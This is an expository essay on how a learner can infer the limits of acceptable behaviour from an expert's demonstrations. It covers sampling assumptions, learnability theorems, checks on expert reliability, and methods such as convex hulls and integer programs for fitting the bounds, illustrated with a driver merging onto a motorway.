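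Suppose rule A permits 10 actions, and rule B permits the same 10 and 10 more. The learner sees five demonstrations, all among the 10 actions that A permits. If the expert picks each demonstration evenly at random from the permitted actions, the probability of these five is (1/10)⁵ under A and (1/20)⁵ under B, which favours A by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. A learner who began with no preference between the two rules would now give A a 97% chance. But if the five actions arose independently of the rule, for instance because the day's tasks required exactly those actions, their probability is the same under both rules and the odds stay at 1 to 1. The learner can then exclude any rule that forbids one of the five actions, but can't use the demonstrations to choose among the remaining rules.

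Psychologists call the first assumption strong sampling and the second weak sampling. The preference for the smaller rule under strong sampling is called the *size principle*, and it helps explain how people learn words. Someone who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians will probably take it to mean Dalmatian, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a coincidence if the word meant dog. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the same principle can explain how people acquire subtle moral distinctions, without appealing to an inborn moral grammar or a special role for emotion.

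An expert who is teaching can provide still stronger evidence than one who samples evenly from the acceptable actions. If B were the rule, a teacher who wanted to show its extent would concentrate on the 10 actions that B allows and A doesn't. Suppose three in four of the teacher's examples would come from those 10. Each of A's actions would then have a probability of 1/40 under B, compared with 1/10 under A, so five examples from A would favour A by 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1.

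But teachers do not always aim to show how far a rule extends. A driving instructor who shows a beginner how to join a motorway will choose comfortable gaps, because the beginner has to learn the manoeuvre first. The beginner can infer very little about the shortest acceptable gap from not seeing short ones. Teachers' explicit warnings can also mislead. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) proposes that teachers prefer short, relevant advice such as "don't do that", which learners mistake for a prohibition. An instructor who says "never merge with less than two seconds" may be giving beginners sound advice, but a learner who records it as the rule will forbid many of the gaps that experienced drivers use.

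An expert who is just doing a job has no reason to show the full range of what is allowed. A driver joins the motorway to get somewhere, and would probably leave much the same gaps if the rule were a little looser or stricter. This is close to weak sampling, but a driver in a hurry may go near the limit, and then the shorter gaps the driver rejects do give information about where that limit is.

Usually the learner does not know which assumption holds, and even a modest doubt greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the learner allows a 10% chance that the expert would have kept to A's 10 actions whichever rule was in force, drawing evenly from them. Dividing the probability of the record under A by its probability under B gives

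1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2⁵) ≈ 7.8.

If the chance of such a habit is 10%, the odds fall from 32 to 1 to about 8 to 1. If the chance is 50%, they fall to less than 2 to 1. More demonstrations hardly help. With a 10% chance of habit, the odds can never exceed 10 to 1, because the habit would explain every demonstration equally well.

The 19 merges show how far the wrong assumption can mislead the learner. The real rule sets a minimum gap of 1.0 second. If the longest gap the traffic offers is 3.2 seconds, the permitted range is 2.2 seconds wide under that rule and 1.8 seconds wide under a stricter minimum of 1.4 seconds. A learner that assumes the driver chose gaps evenly from the permitted range would favour the stricter rule by (2.2/1.8)¹⁹, or about 45 to 1, and so be confident of a false prohibition. But a driver who simply likes some extra room would leave the same gaps under either rule, so the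 right odds would be 1 to 1.

### Gold's limit on learning from acceptable examples

Learning theorists have asked what a learner can work out from acceptable examples when it assumes nothing about how anyone chose them. The classic result is in E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold's learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order, and every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if it reaches the right guess after finitely many sentences and never changes it. Gold proved that if the possible languages include every finite one and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed on all of them.

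The same reasoning applies to rules of any kind. Suppose a delivery firm either has an unknown limit on the number of parcels in a van or has no limit, and the learner sees only loads that comply. Suppose also that the learner always succeeds when there is a limit. If it repeatedly sees loads of one to five parcels, it must eventually settle on a limit of five, since otherwise it would fail for a firm with that limit. If it then sees loads of up to six, it must eventually change its guess to six, and the same happens with seven and every larger number. The whole sequence contains loads of every size, so it could also have come from a firm with no limit, and the learner would never stop changing its guess.

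Examples of forbidden loads would remove the difficulty. The learner could guess "no limit" until it saw a forbidden load, then guess the largest permitted load it had seen. Knowing in advance that a limit exists would also be enough. The learner could then always guess the largest load so far, which is a form of residual prohibition. That guess would eventually be right because every permitted example appears at some point in Gold's setting.

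An expert's record has no such guarantee. If the driver never leaves less than 1.4 seconds, a learner that always guesses the shortest recorded gap will end up at 1.4 and never go lower, however many merges it sees. In other respects Gold's standard is stricter than most learners need, because it requires the learner to find the exact rule even if the examples arrive in the least helpful order. A learner that only has to be probably right, and has information about how the examples were produced, can do better, as the 32-to-1 calculation showed. Without that information, the learner may need an easier goal.

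### Finding one acceptable answer

An easier goal is to act acceptably without identifying the rule. Joshi and colleagues pursue this goal, and the number of demonstrations their learner needs grows only logarithmically with the number of possible rules.

A simple weighting scheme shows why a logarithm can be enough. The learner starts by giving every rule on the list a weight of 1. When a question arrives, it chooses the answer with the greatest total weight of rules in its favour, then looks at the demonstrator's answer. It drops every rule under which the demonstrator's answer would be wrong, and doubles the weight of every rule under which the demonstrator's answer would be right and the learner's wrong.

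This learner can make only a limited number of mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its answers are correct. After each question, the scheme drops the rules that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstrator's, and doubles the weight of those that accept the demonstrator's answer but reject the learner's. Because the learner chose the answer with the most support, the weight added cannot exceed the weight removed, so the total never rises. But the weight of the true rule doubles every time the learner gives a wrong answer. With 1,024 rules that each start at weight 1, ten doublings bring the true rule's weight to 1,024, the whole starting total, so the learner can make at most ten mistakes. Over 1,000 questions, that is an error rate of at most 1%. Joshi and colleagues also build their method from a learner that goes through the demonstrations once, in order.

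The usual alternative, maximum likelihood, chooses from a list of possible demonstrators the one that makes the record most probable. It works well if the list is short and contains the real demonstrator, but even a short list of rules can still allow many demonstrators. If a question has 10 correct answers, a demonstrator might choose with equal probability among the answers in any of 1,023 non-empty subsets, and two such questions give more than a million combinations.

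Maximum likelihood can fail when it relies on a wrong assumption about how the expert chooses among acceptable actions. Suppose that on one slip road the driver always merges behind a lorry. Rule S allows merging behind the lorry or ahead of it. Rule T forbids merging ahead but allows ten actions, which are merging behind the lorry and waiting at any of nine points on the slip road. If the learner assumes that the driver is equally likely to pick any acceptable action, each demonstration has a probability of 1/2 under S and 1/10 under T. After five merges the likelihood ratio is 3,125 to 1 in favour of S, and a learner that behaves as the fitted model does will merge ahead of the lorry half the time. If T is the real rule, every merge ahead is unacceptable, and further demonstrations only make the learner more confident in S. The weighting scheme avoids this error because both rules allow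 merging behind the lorry.

Joshi and colleagues argue that, when the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a short list of possible rules is a weaker assumption than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. Any list of demonstrators can be turned into a list of rules that is at most as long, where each rule counts an answer as correct if and only if the corresponding demonstrator might give it. Such a rule is another case of residual prohibition, but it forbids whatever is outside the demonstrator's whole repertoire rather than whatever is missing from the record. Acting on it does no harm, since answers from the repertoire are also correct under the real rule. But it may be badly wrong as a description of the bounds, because it forbids every acceptable answer that the demonstrator never gives.

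### When demonstrations are much weaker than other feedback

Hanneke and colleagues study learning without the strong assumption of a finite list of rules. They compare three kinds of feedback. In the motorway example, a learner with *full-set feedback* sees every acceptable gap in each situation. With *bandit feedback*, it proposes one gap and finds out whether it is acceptable. With *demonstrations*, it sees one acceptable gap that someone else chose. In all three cases, the learner only has to produce one acceptable action in each new situation.

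The paper's three-answer example shows how much less demonstrations can reveal than bandit feedback. If the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the learner cannot distinguish the case where 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3, from the case where only 2 and 3 are correct. With bandit feedback, the learner could find out at once by trying answer 1 and seeing whether it is correct.

The learner cannot pick out an answer that is sure to be safe in both cases. In the second case, answer 1 is always wrong, while answers 2 and 3 are both safe. But in the first case only one of those two is correct for each question, and there may be no pattern to which one. The learner can then only guess between them on new questions, and will be wrong about half the time. No number of demonstrations changes this as long as there are always new questions.

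Hanneke and colleagues turn the example into a general condition. The *intersection* of several candidate rules is a new rule that accepts an answer only if all of them do. A demonstrator whose answers always lie in the intersection obeys every one of those rules, so the learner cannot tell from the record which rule is the real one. The learner must therefore do well under all of them together, which amounts to learning the intersection. In the example, the first kind of rule accepts 1 and exactly one of 2 and 3, and the second kind accepts both 2 and 3. Their intersection accepts a single answer, 2 or 3, that varies from question to question without any pattern, so nobody can learn it from a sample of questions.

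The theorem covers problems with finitely many possible answers and at most ℓ correct answers to any question. For these problems, demonstrations are enough for learning if and only if full sets are enough for learning every intersection of up to ℓ + 1 candidate rules. Intersecting more rules creates no new kind of difficulty, because if several sets of correct answers have no answer in common, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of them already have none in common. To find these, one can start with any one of the sets, which has at most ℓ members, and for each member add another set that lacks it.

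Even where demonstrations are enough, the learner may need very many of them. Let ε be the target error rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, full sets require a number of examples proportional to 1/ε. Bandit feedback does too, with an extra factor for the number of possible answers. The bound for demonstrations is proportional to 1/ε^ℓ, and Hanneke and colleagues show that no method can improve on the exponent in the worst case. With up to three correct answers per question (ℓ = 3) and a target error rate of 1%, 1/ε is 100 and 1/ε³ is a million.

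This is consistent with the logarithm that Joshi and colleagues found. If the three-answer example had only 1,000 possible questions, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign a 2 or a 3 to each of them. The list of rules would be finite, but its logarithm would be about 1,000, so the guarantee would be useful only once the learner had seen most of the questions. A learner can manage with few demonstrations when the list of rules is short enough to exclude arbitrary patterns. A list of minimum gaps in tenths of a second is that short, but a list that allows a different minimum for every combination of weather, speed and vehicle may not be.

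### Giving more than one answer

Demonstrators also make mistakes. When they do, even a learner with a short list of rules may need far more data. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that much of the extra data is unnecessary if the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts. To come within ε of the success rate of a demonstrator who may be imperfect, a learner that gives one answer can need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε². With two or more answers, the number is proportional to 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is.

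Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, *a* and *b*, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% when ε = 0.01. A learner that answers at random is correct 50% of the time, which is not close enough to the demonstrator's rate. To get close enough, it has to find out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours, and that takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that may give two answers gives both and is certain to include the correct one.

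Allowing still more answers reduces the number of demonstrations needed, which depends on log *N* / log *k* instead of log *N* for *N* rules and *k* answers. This extra saving can disappear if the learner must match the demonstrator under every rule on the list at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

Multiple answers are useful when something can identify the good one afterwards. A programmer can run two candidate programs and keep the one that works, but a car cannot try merging into two gaps before choosing between them. The two answers also do not amount to learned bounds, because a learner that treated both *a* and *b* as acceptable in the two-answer example would always permit something unacceptable.

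### Acting acceptably and knowing the bounds

All of these guarantees concern how well the learner acts. Acting acceptably requires only one admissible action in each situation, so a learner can do it perfectly and still know almost nothing about the bounds of the admissible set.

The 19 merges are an extreme case. Suppose the learner's list contains 14 rules, with minimum gaps from 0.1 to 1.4 seconds in steps of a tenth. All 19 merges are acceptable under every rule, and so is always waiting for a gap of 2 seconds. If the learner did that, the weighting scheme would never drop a rule or double a weight, because both the demonstrations and the learner's choices would satisfy every rule. After a thousand more merges like these, the learner would still have made no mistakes, and it would still give a minimum of 0.1 seconds the same weight as a minimum of 1.4.

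If a car always has a 2-second gap available, not knowing whether shorter gaps are acceptable does no harm. It becomes a problem when traffic is so dense that the longest gap is 1.2 seconds, because the car can no longer copy what the driver did, and whether it should merge depends on whether 1.2 seconds is acceptable. It is also a problem if someone uses the learned bounds to judge other drivers' merges, or to restrain a program that looks for the quickest merge allowed.

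This is also why the choice of closure principle matters more for learning bounds than for choosing actions. Under either principle, a learner can act by keeping to gaps like the driver's. But natural liberty permits a gap of 1.2 seconds and residual prohibition forbids it, and the learner can't tell from the 19 merges which is right without knowing more about how the driver chose. The possible harm to the driver behind is a reason to start from residual prohibition, in line with the caution that Nichols and Gaus observed in their participants. That reason rests on a judgement about which error is worse, so it is not evidence of where the limit lies.

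Bandit feedback would supply such evidence. If the learner could ask the driver whether a given gap is acceptable, without trying it on the road, it could halve the list of 14 rules with each question and find the limit in at most four questions. But it would learn only what the driver believes the rule is.

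## Checking the expert before using the traces

Before fitting any bounds, a learner can investigate how the driver formed a belief about the rule and test how consistently the driver applies it. The belief's origin partly determines whether it is worth learning.

### When experience produces sound judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to debate how far to trust experienced professionals and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, and Klein for studies of fire commanders and others who decide well under pressure. They agreed that skill requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can notice reliably indicate what will happen next or what an action will lead to. The expert also needs a chance to learn those regularities through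 long practice with rapid and clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good bets improve a player's chances even though many of them lose.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe that most professions have it, so a learner needs to check the expert's skill at the particular judgement it wants to learn, rather than rely on a job title.

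The motorway driver shows why this is a problem for learning bounds. Joining a motorway smoothly is a skill that meets both conditions, since a driver who misjudges the speed of the traffic finds out within seconds. But the driver gets little feedback about the shortest acceptable gap. A merge with a gap of 0.8 seconds usually ends without incident, even though it was too short, and a driver who never goes below 1.4 seconds learns nothing about 1.2. An expert can therefore be excellent at the work and still have learned little from it about where the limits are. This is less of a worry if someone taught the expert the rule explicitly, or if crossing the limit has an immediate effect, as when a machine cuts out.

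Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches seemed correct.

Asking experts how sure they are is a poor substitute for examining their experience. Confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is, and people can't tell a skilled intuition from a mere impression by how it feels. But in Klein's experience, weather forecasters and engineers, who work with standard methods and clear feedback, tend to decline questions outside their competence. That is a reason to trust experts' confidence, but only where the two conditions already hold.

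### An index that needs no answer key

Good conditions make skill possible without showing that a particular person has acquired it. The obvious test is to count mistakes, but that requires an answer key, and a learner that had one would not need the expert. In 2003 David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that does without. Someone who judges well should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case on different occasions. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index*, or CWS, is the ratio

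CWS = variation across different cases / variation across repeats of the same case.

In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) compute both quantities as mean squares, the usual measure in analysis of variance. Suppose two drivers each merge twice in three simulated traffic situations, leaving these gaps, in seconds.

| Traffic | First driver | Second driver |
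|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.5, 1.7 | 1.6, 2.2 |
| Moderate | 2.1, 2.3 | 2.5, 1.9 |
| Fast | 2.7, 2.9 | 2.2, 2.8 |

The first driver's averages for the three situations are 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8, and the overall average is 2.2. The squared distances from the overall average add up to 0.72. Multiplying by the two repeats and dividing by two (the number of situations minus one) gives 0.72 as the variation across cases. Each gap is 0.1 seconds from the average for its situation, so the six squared distances add up to 0.06, and dividing by three gives 0.02 as the variation across repeats. The index is 0.72 / 0.02 = 36. The same steps for the second driver give 0.18 / 0.18 = 1, about what we would expect from a driver who ignores the traffic and varies at random. Both drivers have the same average gap, so comparing averages would not have shown this difference.

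Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks that do have right answers. Twenty students did sums and multiplications in their heads under time pressure, with 64 problems at each level of difficulty and every problem shown twice. The students' rankings by CWS and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46. For twelve experienced golfers putting from nine positions, the correlation was 0.68. So the index picks up some skill, though far from all of it, and samples this small leave a lot of room for chance. Agreement with the group's average answer tracked accuracy closely in both experiments, but a learner with only one expert can't use that measure.

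Several further tests involved air traffic control. In simulations that Weiss and colleagues summarise, scores fell as the number of aircraft rose. Scores also kept rising with training after counts of accidents and intrusion errors had stopped improving. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) likewise found, with simulated control teams, that an index based on how long aircraft took to cross the sector was more sensitive to practice than operational errors were. This sensitivity helps when checking experts, who make so few errors that an error count soon stops distinguishing between them. In high-fidelity simulations with working controllers, higher scores were associated with fewer separation errors, in which aircraft come too close together.

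An expert can be consistently wrong. If the first driver had left 0.8 seconds less every time, the gaps in slow traffic would have been 0.7 and 0.9 seconds, which both break the rule. The index would still be 36, because subtracting a constant changes neither kind of variation. Weiss and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

For learning bounds, even "necessary" needs a qualification, because the index assumes that the right response differs from case to case. If someone asked the driver for the shortest acceptable gap in each of the three situations, the correct answer under this road's fixed rule would be 1.0 second every time. A driver who answered perfectly would show no variation of either kind, so the index would be zero divided by zero. It makes more sense to show the driver examples of merges with gaps of, say, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5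 seconds and ask whether each is acceptable, because the correct answers would then vary.

Measuring what the expert does instead of what the expert would accept causes a similar problem. A satisficing driver who picks more or less arbitrarily among comfortable gaps will look erratic and score low, even if they never do anything unacceptable.

### How much experts differ from themselves

In a *noise audit*, an organisation gives the same cases to several of its professionals, sometimes more than once, and measures how much their answers vary. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard division of this variation into three parts. *Level noise* is the difference between people's averages, as when one driver leaves longer gaps than another everywhere. *Stable pattern noise* is a lasting difference in how people respond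 to particular cases, as when one driver is unusually wary of lorries. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person from one time to another, due to factors such as tiredness or hurry.

The evidence is limited. Dlugos and colleagues screened about 2,000 search results and found 14 studies of doctors, none of which used the term "noise" in this sense. One study asked surgeons about the same patients at two different times, and in 12 of 19 test cases at least a fifth of the answers were reversed. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed with one another in only 5 of the 19. However, agreement was above 95% in 8 of 9 control cases, so an expert's measured reliability depends heavily on how hard the chosen cases are.

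Doerwald-Munoz, Hayward and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity*, had 20 radiation therapists grade the redness of patients' skin from 0 to 4. The therapists graded 60 photographs of whole treatment areas and 98 close-ups, all of them twice. Depending on the therapist, between 45% and 88% of the images received exactly the same grade both times. At least 98% of the repeated grades were within one step of each other, but a single step matters when a clinic changes the treatment at a particular grade. The true consistency may be lower, because the second session could be only three hours after the first and showed the images in the same order, so therapists may have remembered some of their answers.

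Raters' agreement with their own earlier decisions covers a similar range when there are only two possible answers. In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability of a 4-point cervical artery dissection*, five raters used a decision tool to judge whether 40 patients, some real and some simulated, needed referral for a suspected tear in a neck artery. In a second round, they made the same decision 75% to 98% of the time.

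Occasion noise is sometimes visible in ordinary work records. Radiology Business' *‘Hungry judge effect’* describes an analysis of MRI reports in which radiologists' scores varied with the time of day and peaked towards the end of the shift. Five radiologists showed the effect individually, and the other 21 still showed it as a group. A learner with a large enough trace could run the same check on one expert, provided the difficulty of the cases doesn't also change during the day.

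Occasion noise is the only kind of noise that a learner can hope to average out. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple weighted formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was fitted to. This was apparently because it applied the clinician's policy consistently, though it would also have repeated any mistakes in that policy.

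### How much experts differ from one another

*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) measured both kinds of variation in the same people. Five experienced controllers and nine trainees worked through ten two-minute scenarios. Four of these were versions of one scenario, disguised by mirroring and by placing unrelated scenarios in between. In the repeated scenario, two aircraft flew at equal speed on paths that crossed at right angles, and would come too close after 104 seconds unless the participant intervened.

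Every participant was consistent in at least one respect, such as always sending the same aircraft behind the other, but the group as a whole had no preferred solution. Matching any one of four patterns counted as consistent, which is a lenient standard. By a stricter standard they varied a good deal, as eight of the 14 turned the first aircraft twice and the second twice. This was not a fault, because the researchers had designed the conflict so that both aircraft had identical options. Westin and colleagues describe a more troubling result from an earlier project, which gave controllers computer advice that was sometimes an undisclosed replay of their own recorded solution. The controllers rejected their own solutions almost 25% of the time.

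Experts can disagree widely when the options are not equivalent. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, three shoulder specialists chose the same treatment in only 13 of 40 fictional cases. Readingraphics, a publisher of book summaries, reports that in an insurance company's noise audit, the median difference between two underwriters pricing the same client was 55% of the average of their two prices. For example, one might quote $9,500 and the other $16,700.

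Some of this disagreement comes from missing information. In *Impact of Next-Generation Sequencing on Surgical Decision-Making in Branch-Duct IPMN*, 130 physicians decided how to manage patients with a type of pancreatic cyst that can become cancerous. At first their choices matched 56.6% of the time, compared with about 55% expected by chance. After they saw the result of a genetic test, their choices matched 79.5% of the time. Experts who guess differently about an unknown fact may have the same standards, so a record is much easier to interpret if it includes what the expert knew at the time.

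In other cases, experts seem to apply different standards. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Readers in Contrast-Enhanced Harmonic Imaging Endoscopic Ultrasound Interpretation* reports how doctors read scans of 118 patients with pancreatic masses. On one feature, how quickly the contrast agent washed out, the senior readers agreed less often than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random carelessness would lower agreement to chance but not reliably below it. The paper attributes this to systematic differences in how the senior readers used the categories.

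### What one expert's record leaves out

If the three kinds of noise are independent, their variances add up:

total disagreement = level noise + stable pattern noise + occasion noise.

A record of one expert, with no repeated cases, can't reliably separate any of these from real differences between the cases. Repeating some cases reveals occasion noise. The other two can't be detected however long the record is, because they are differences between the expert and people who aren't in it.

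*Ultrasound Measurement of Plantar Fascia Thickness* gives a rough idea of how large the hidden share can be. An expert and a student measured the thickness of a band of tissue in the foot. The study reports intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in measurements reflects real differences between the people measured. The correlation was 0.94 when either examiner repeated their own measurements and 0.74 between the two examiners. At face value, 26% of the variation was measurement error, and only 6% would show up in one examiner's repeats. The remaining 20%, about three-quarters of the error, would not show up in a record from either examiner alone.

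This is only an illustration. It rests on two people, one of them a beginner, and treats the two correlations as if they were on exactly the same scale. The hidden share will be smaller in work where people vary a lot from day to day. But the calculation also omits some hidden error, because a mistake that every expert makes produces no disagreement and so doesn't count as noise.

### Four checks

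A learner with access to the expert can run four checks before fitting anything. They take little effort compared with collecting the traces, and each covers something the others don't.

Inserting repeated cases measures the expert's occasion noise. Motorway traffic does not repeat itself, so the driver would have to judge recorded or simulated merges. Westin and colleagues' design is a good model, with mirrored copies hidden among unrelated cases. Doerwald-Munoz and colleagues recommend changing the order and waiting at least a week between sessions. Most of the repeats should be close calls, because nearly everyone will be consistent about gaps of 0.2 and 4 seconds. There also need to be enough of them, because an expert who reverses 10% of such judgements has a 35% chance of getting through ten repeats without a reversal. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 repeats. This check cannot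 detect a mistake that the expert makes every time.

One check is to have the driver review the 19 merges, ideally on video, and mark any that should not have happened. This is the most direct way to find slips, which are by definition actions the expert would reject on reflection. It cannot find systematic errors, because the expert believes those actions are acceptable. The driver should be asked whether each action was unacceptable, rather than "would you do this again?", because the controllers who turned down their own solutions may only have preferred a different one that day. Some experts will also mark an acceptable action because it turned out badly, or pass over a bad one out of embarrassment.

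*Checking outcomes.* This is the only one of the four checks that does not depend on anybody's opinion of the rule, so it can expose an error that the whole profession shares. It is limited because unacceptable actions usually turn out fine. If one merge in a hundred at 0.8 seconds led to a collision, a driver who made 19 such merges would have an 83% chance of no collision. Milder and more frequent signs, such as how hard the car behind had to brake, are more useful, although someone must decide how much braking is too much. Some rules, such as those about fairness or courtesy, may have no outcome to measure.

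*A second expert can work through a small sample of the same cases.* The second expert should decide each case before seeing what the first one did, since people's judgements drift towards an answer they have already seen. Afterwards, the second expert can say whether the first one's action would also have been acceptable, because two experts may choose different actions from the same admissible set. Only this check reveals level noise and stable pattern noise. Finding out who is right, or whether a difference is an error or a habit, takes further work. For example, if the two experts agree on 82% of yes-or-no judgements, both could be right 90% of the time, with independent errors, or one could always be right and the other right 82% of the time.

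A third expert can break that tie. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) describes a method that estimates each rater's competence from the pattern of agreement alone. In a simple version, suppose the first two experts agree with each other 82% of the time, and each agrees with the third 74% of the time. If all three do better than chance, make independent errors and are equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable cases, the only solution is that the first two are right 90% of the time and the third 80%. In the paper's tests on 1,200 simulated data sets, the estimates held up when raters leaned towards one answer, provided their competence was high. Independence is harder to secure, because three drivers who learned the same wrong rule from the same instructor would agree almost perfectly, and the method would rate them all as excellent.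 The extra experts should therefore have trained somewhere else.

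## Fitting the bounds from the traces

Even if the driver passes every check and none of the 19 merges is a mistake, the learner still has to infer a limit from the record. It can permit the recorded gaps and whatever follows from them. It can also forbid openings that the driver refused even though they would have served the driver's objective better.

### Working outward from what the driver did

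The simplest learned bounds are the range of the recorded gaps, which permits only gaps from 1.4 to 3.2 seconds. The driver's own next gap could fall outside this range. Assume that the gaps are independent draws from one distribution, whatever its shape, and that no two are equal. After a 20th merge, each of the 20 gaps is equally likely to be the shortest, so the newest has a 1/20 chance of being the shortest and, likewise, a 1/20 chance of being the longest. After *n* merges, the chance that the next gap falls outside the range is therefore 2/(*n* + 1). For 19 merges that is 10%, including a 5% chance of a gap below 1.4 seconds.

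Since this driver never errs, any such gap would be acceptable and the learned bounds would wrongly forbid it. Cutting the chance of a shorter gap to 1% takes 99 merges. This chance describes the driver's behaviour rather than the rule, so it shrinks as merges accumulate even if the driver never goes near 1.0 second. The calculation also requires independent, typical merges, so 19 merges from one quiet week would be a poor guide to the gaps this driver leaves in heavy traffic.

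If we permit the unrecorded gaps inside the range, we also assume that acceptable gaps form an unbroken range. This is true of gaps on this road but not of every kind of action. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not halfway between. Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing whole ways of behaving, called policies, instead of averaging individual actions.

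Their method describes each policy π by its *feature expectations*. A feature is something the learner can measure at every step, such as whether the car is speeding or braking harshly. Its expectation is the average total over a trip:

**f**(π) = average of the sum over all steps *t* of γ*ᵗ* × **f**(*sₜ*, *aₜ*).

The number γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count less. Lindner and colleagues assume that each rule caps some weighted sum of these expectations. The learner does not know the weights, the caps or how many rules there are.

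Suppose one safe style of driving averages 10 seconds of speeding and 2 harsh brakings per trip, while another averages 2 seconds and 6 brakings. A driver who tosses a coin before each trip to choose between them averages 6 seconds and 4 brakings. If a rule assigns 1 point per second of speeding and 2 points per harsh braking, and caps the average at 15 points, then both styles score 14 and so does the mixture. With any other weights, the mixture would still be within the cap if both styles were, because its score is the average of theirs. The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points for the demonstrated policies. Any new policy whose feature expectations fall inside the hull is safe.

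Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee that a policy outside the hull is safe. Each flat side of the hull caps a weighted sum of the features, so it is a possible rule. The demonstrations are consistent with the real rules being exactly these caps, in which case every policy outside the hull would break at least one.

The guarantee depends on suitable features. If the only feature were the length of the gap, a policy that alternated between gaps of 0.2 and 2.8 seconds would average 1.5 seconds and fall inside the hull of the 19 merges, although half its merges would be dangerous. Recording how often each gap occurs, with gaps measured in tenths of a second, removes this error because the rule then caps the frequency of every gap below 1.0 seconds at zero. But the hull then contains only mixtures of recorded gaps, so it excludes 2.0 seconds if the driver never left that gap.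 The range from 1.4 to 3.2 seconds therefore comes from assuming that any gap between two acceptable gaps is also acceptable, which the theorem about mixtures does not establish.

Relying on one expert causes another difficulty, because the method expects demonstrations of several policies with different aims. If all 19 merges are runs of a single policy, they determine one point, and the hull is just that point. A single driver could supply more points by driving with different aims, for example getting to work quickly on some days and not waking a sleeping child on others.

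Lindner and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds and at a simulated crossroads. The experts were programs that optimised different objectives under the same constraints, so they always obeyed them. At the crossroads, driving within the learned bounds was always safe, but it earned high rewards only after about 200 demonstrations. When the hull was small, the software sometimes failed to find any behaviour inside it and left the car stopped before the crossroads. Methods that inferred a reward rather than bounds usually avoided crashes, but broke speed limits and came too close to other vehicles.

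In another test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. It still drove safely and performed well using the hull, which partly answers Kim and colleagues' objection that a learner restricted to mixtures cannot generalise. In theory, though, the learner must see every relevant corner of the true safe set to lose no performance at all. For a set with 20 corners, it needs about 2,400 optimal demonstrations to have a 95% chance of doing so, according to Lindner and colleagues' formula.

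### Working inward from what the driver refused

On the optimising reading, every cheaper path that meets the known limits breaks the hidden one somewhere, but the learner does not know where. Chou and colleagues combine many such clues in an *integer program*, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions. They divide the space into cells and give each cell a variable, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The program then imposes two conditions:

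- Every cell on a demonstrated path has the value 0.
- The values along every cheaper path add up to at least 1.

Any assignment that meets both conditions is a possible constraint. To find which cells are certainly forbidden, the learner goes through the cells that no demonstration has cleared, one at a time. It sets the cell to 0 and checks whether any assignment still meets both conditions. If none does, that cell is forbidden under every possible constraint.

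There may be far too many paths that score better than the demonstration to list, so Chou and colleagues sample them. They start from one such path, alter it by a random amount in a random direction, keep the result within the set of better-scoring paths, and repeat. The most useful samples differ from the demonstration at a single point, because then only that point can be breaking the rule.

A small example shows how much the shorter paths add. A demonstrator in a grid of 25 cells takes the shortest route around a U-shaped obstacle. Each cell may be forbidden or allowed, so there are initially 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible constraints.

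| Demonstrations seen | Possible constraints left, using demonstrated paths only | Possible constraints left, using cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the expert has visited 17 of the 25 cells. The other 8 could each be forbidden or allowed, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. Because the expert did not take better-scoring paths through these cells, six of them must be forbidden, and so must at least one of the remaining two, which leaves three possibilities. More demonstrations could not rule out any of the three by the same argument, because no better-scoring path goes through only one of the two cells.

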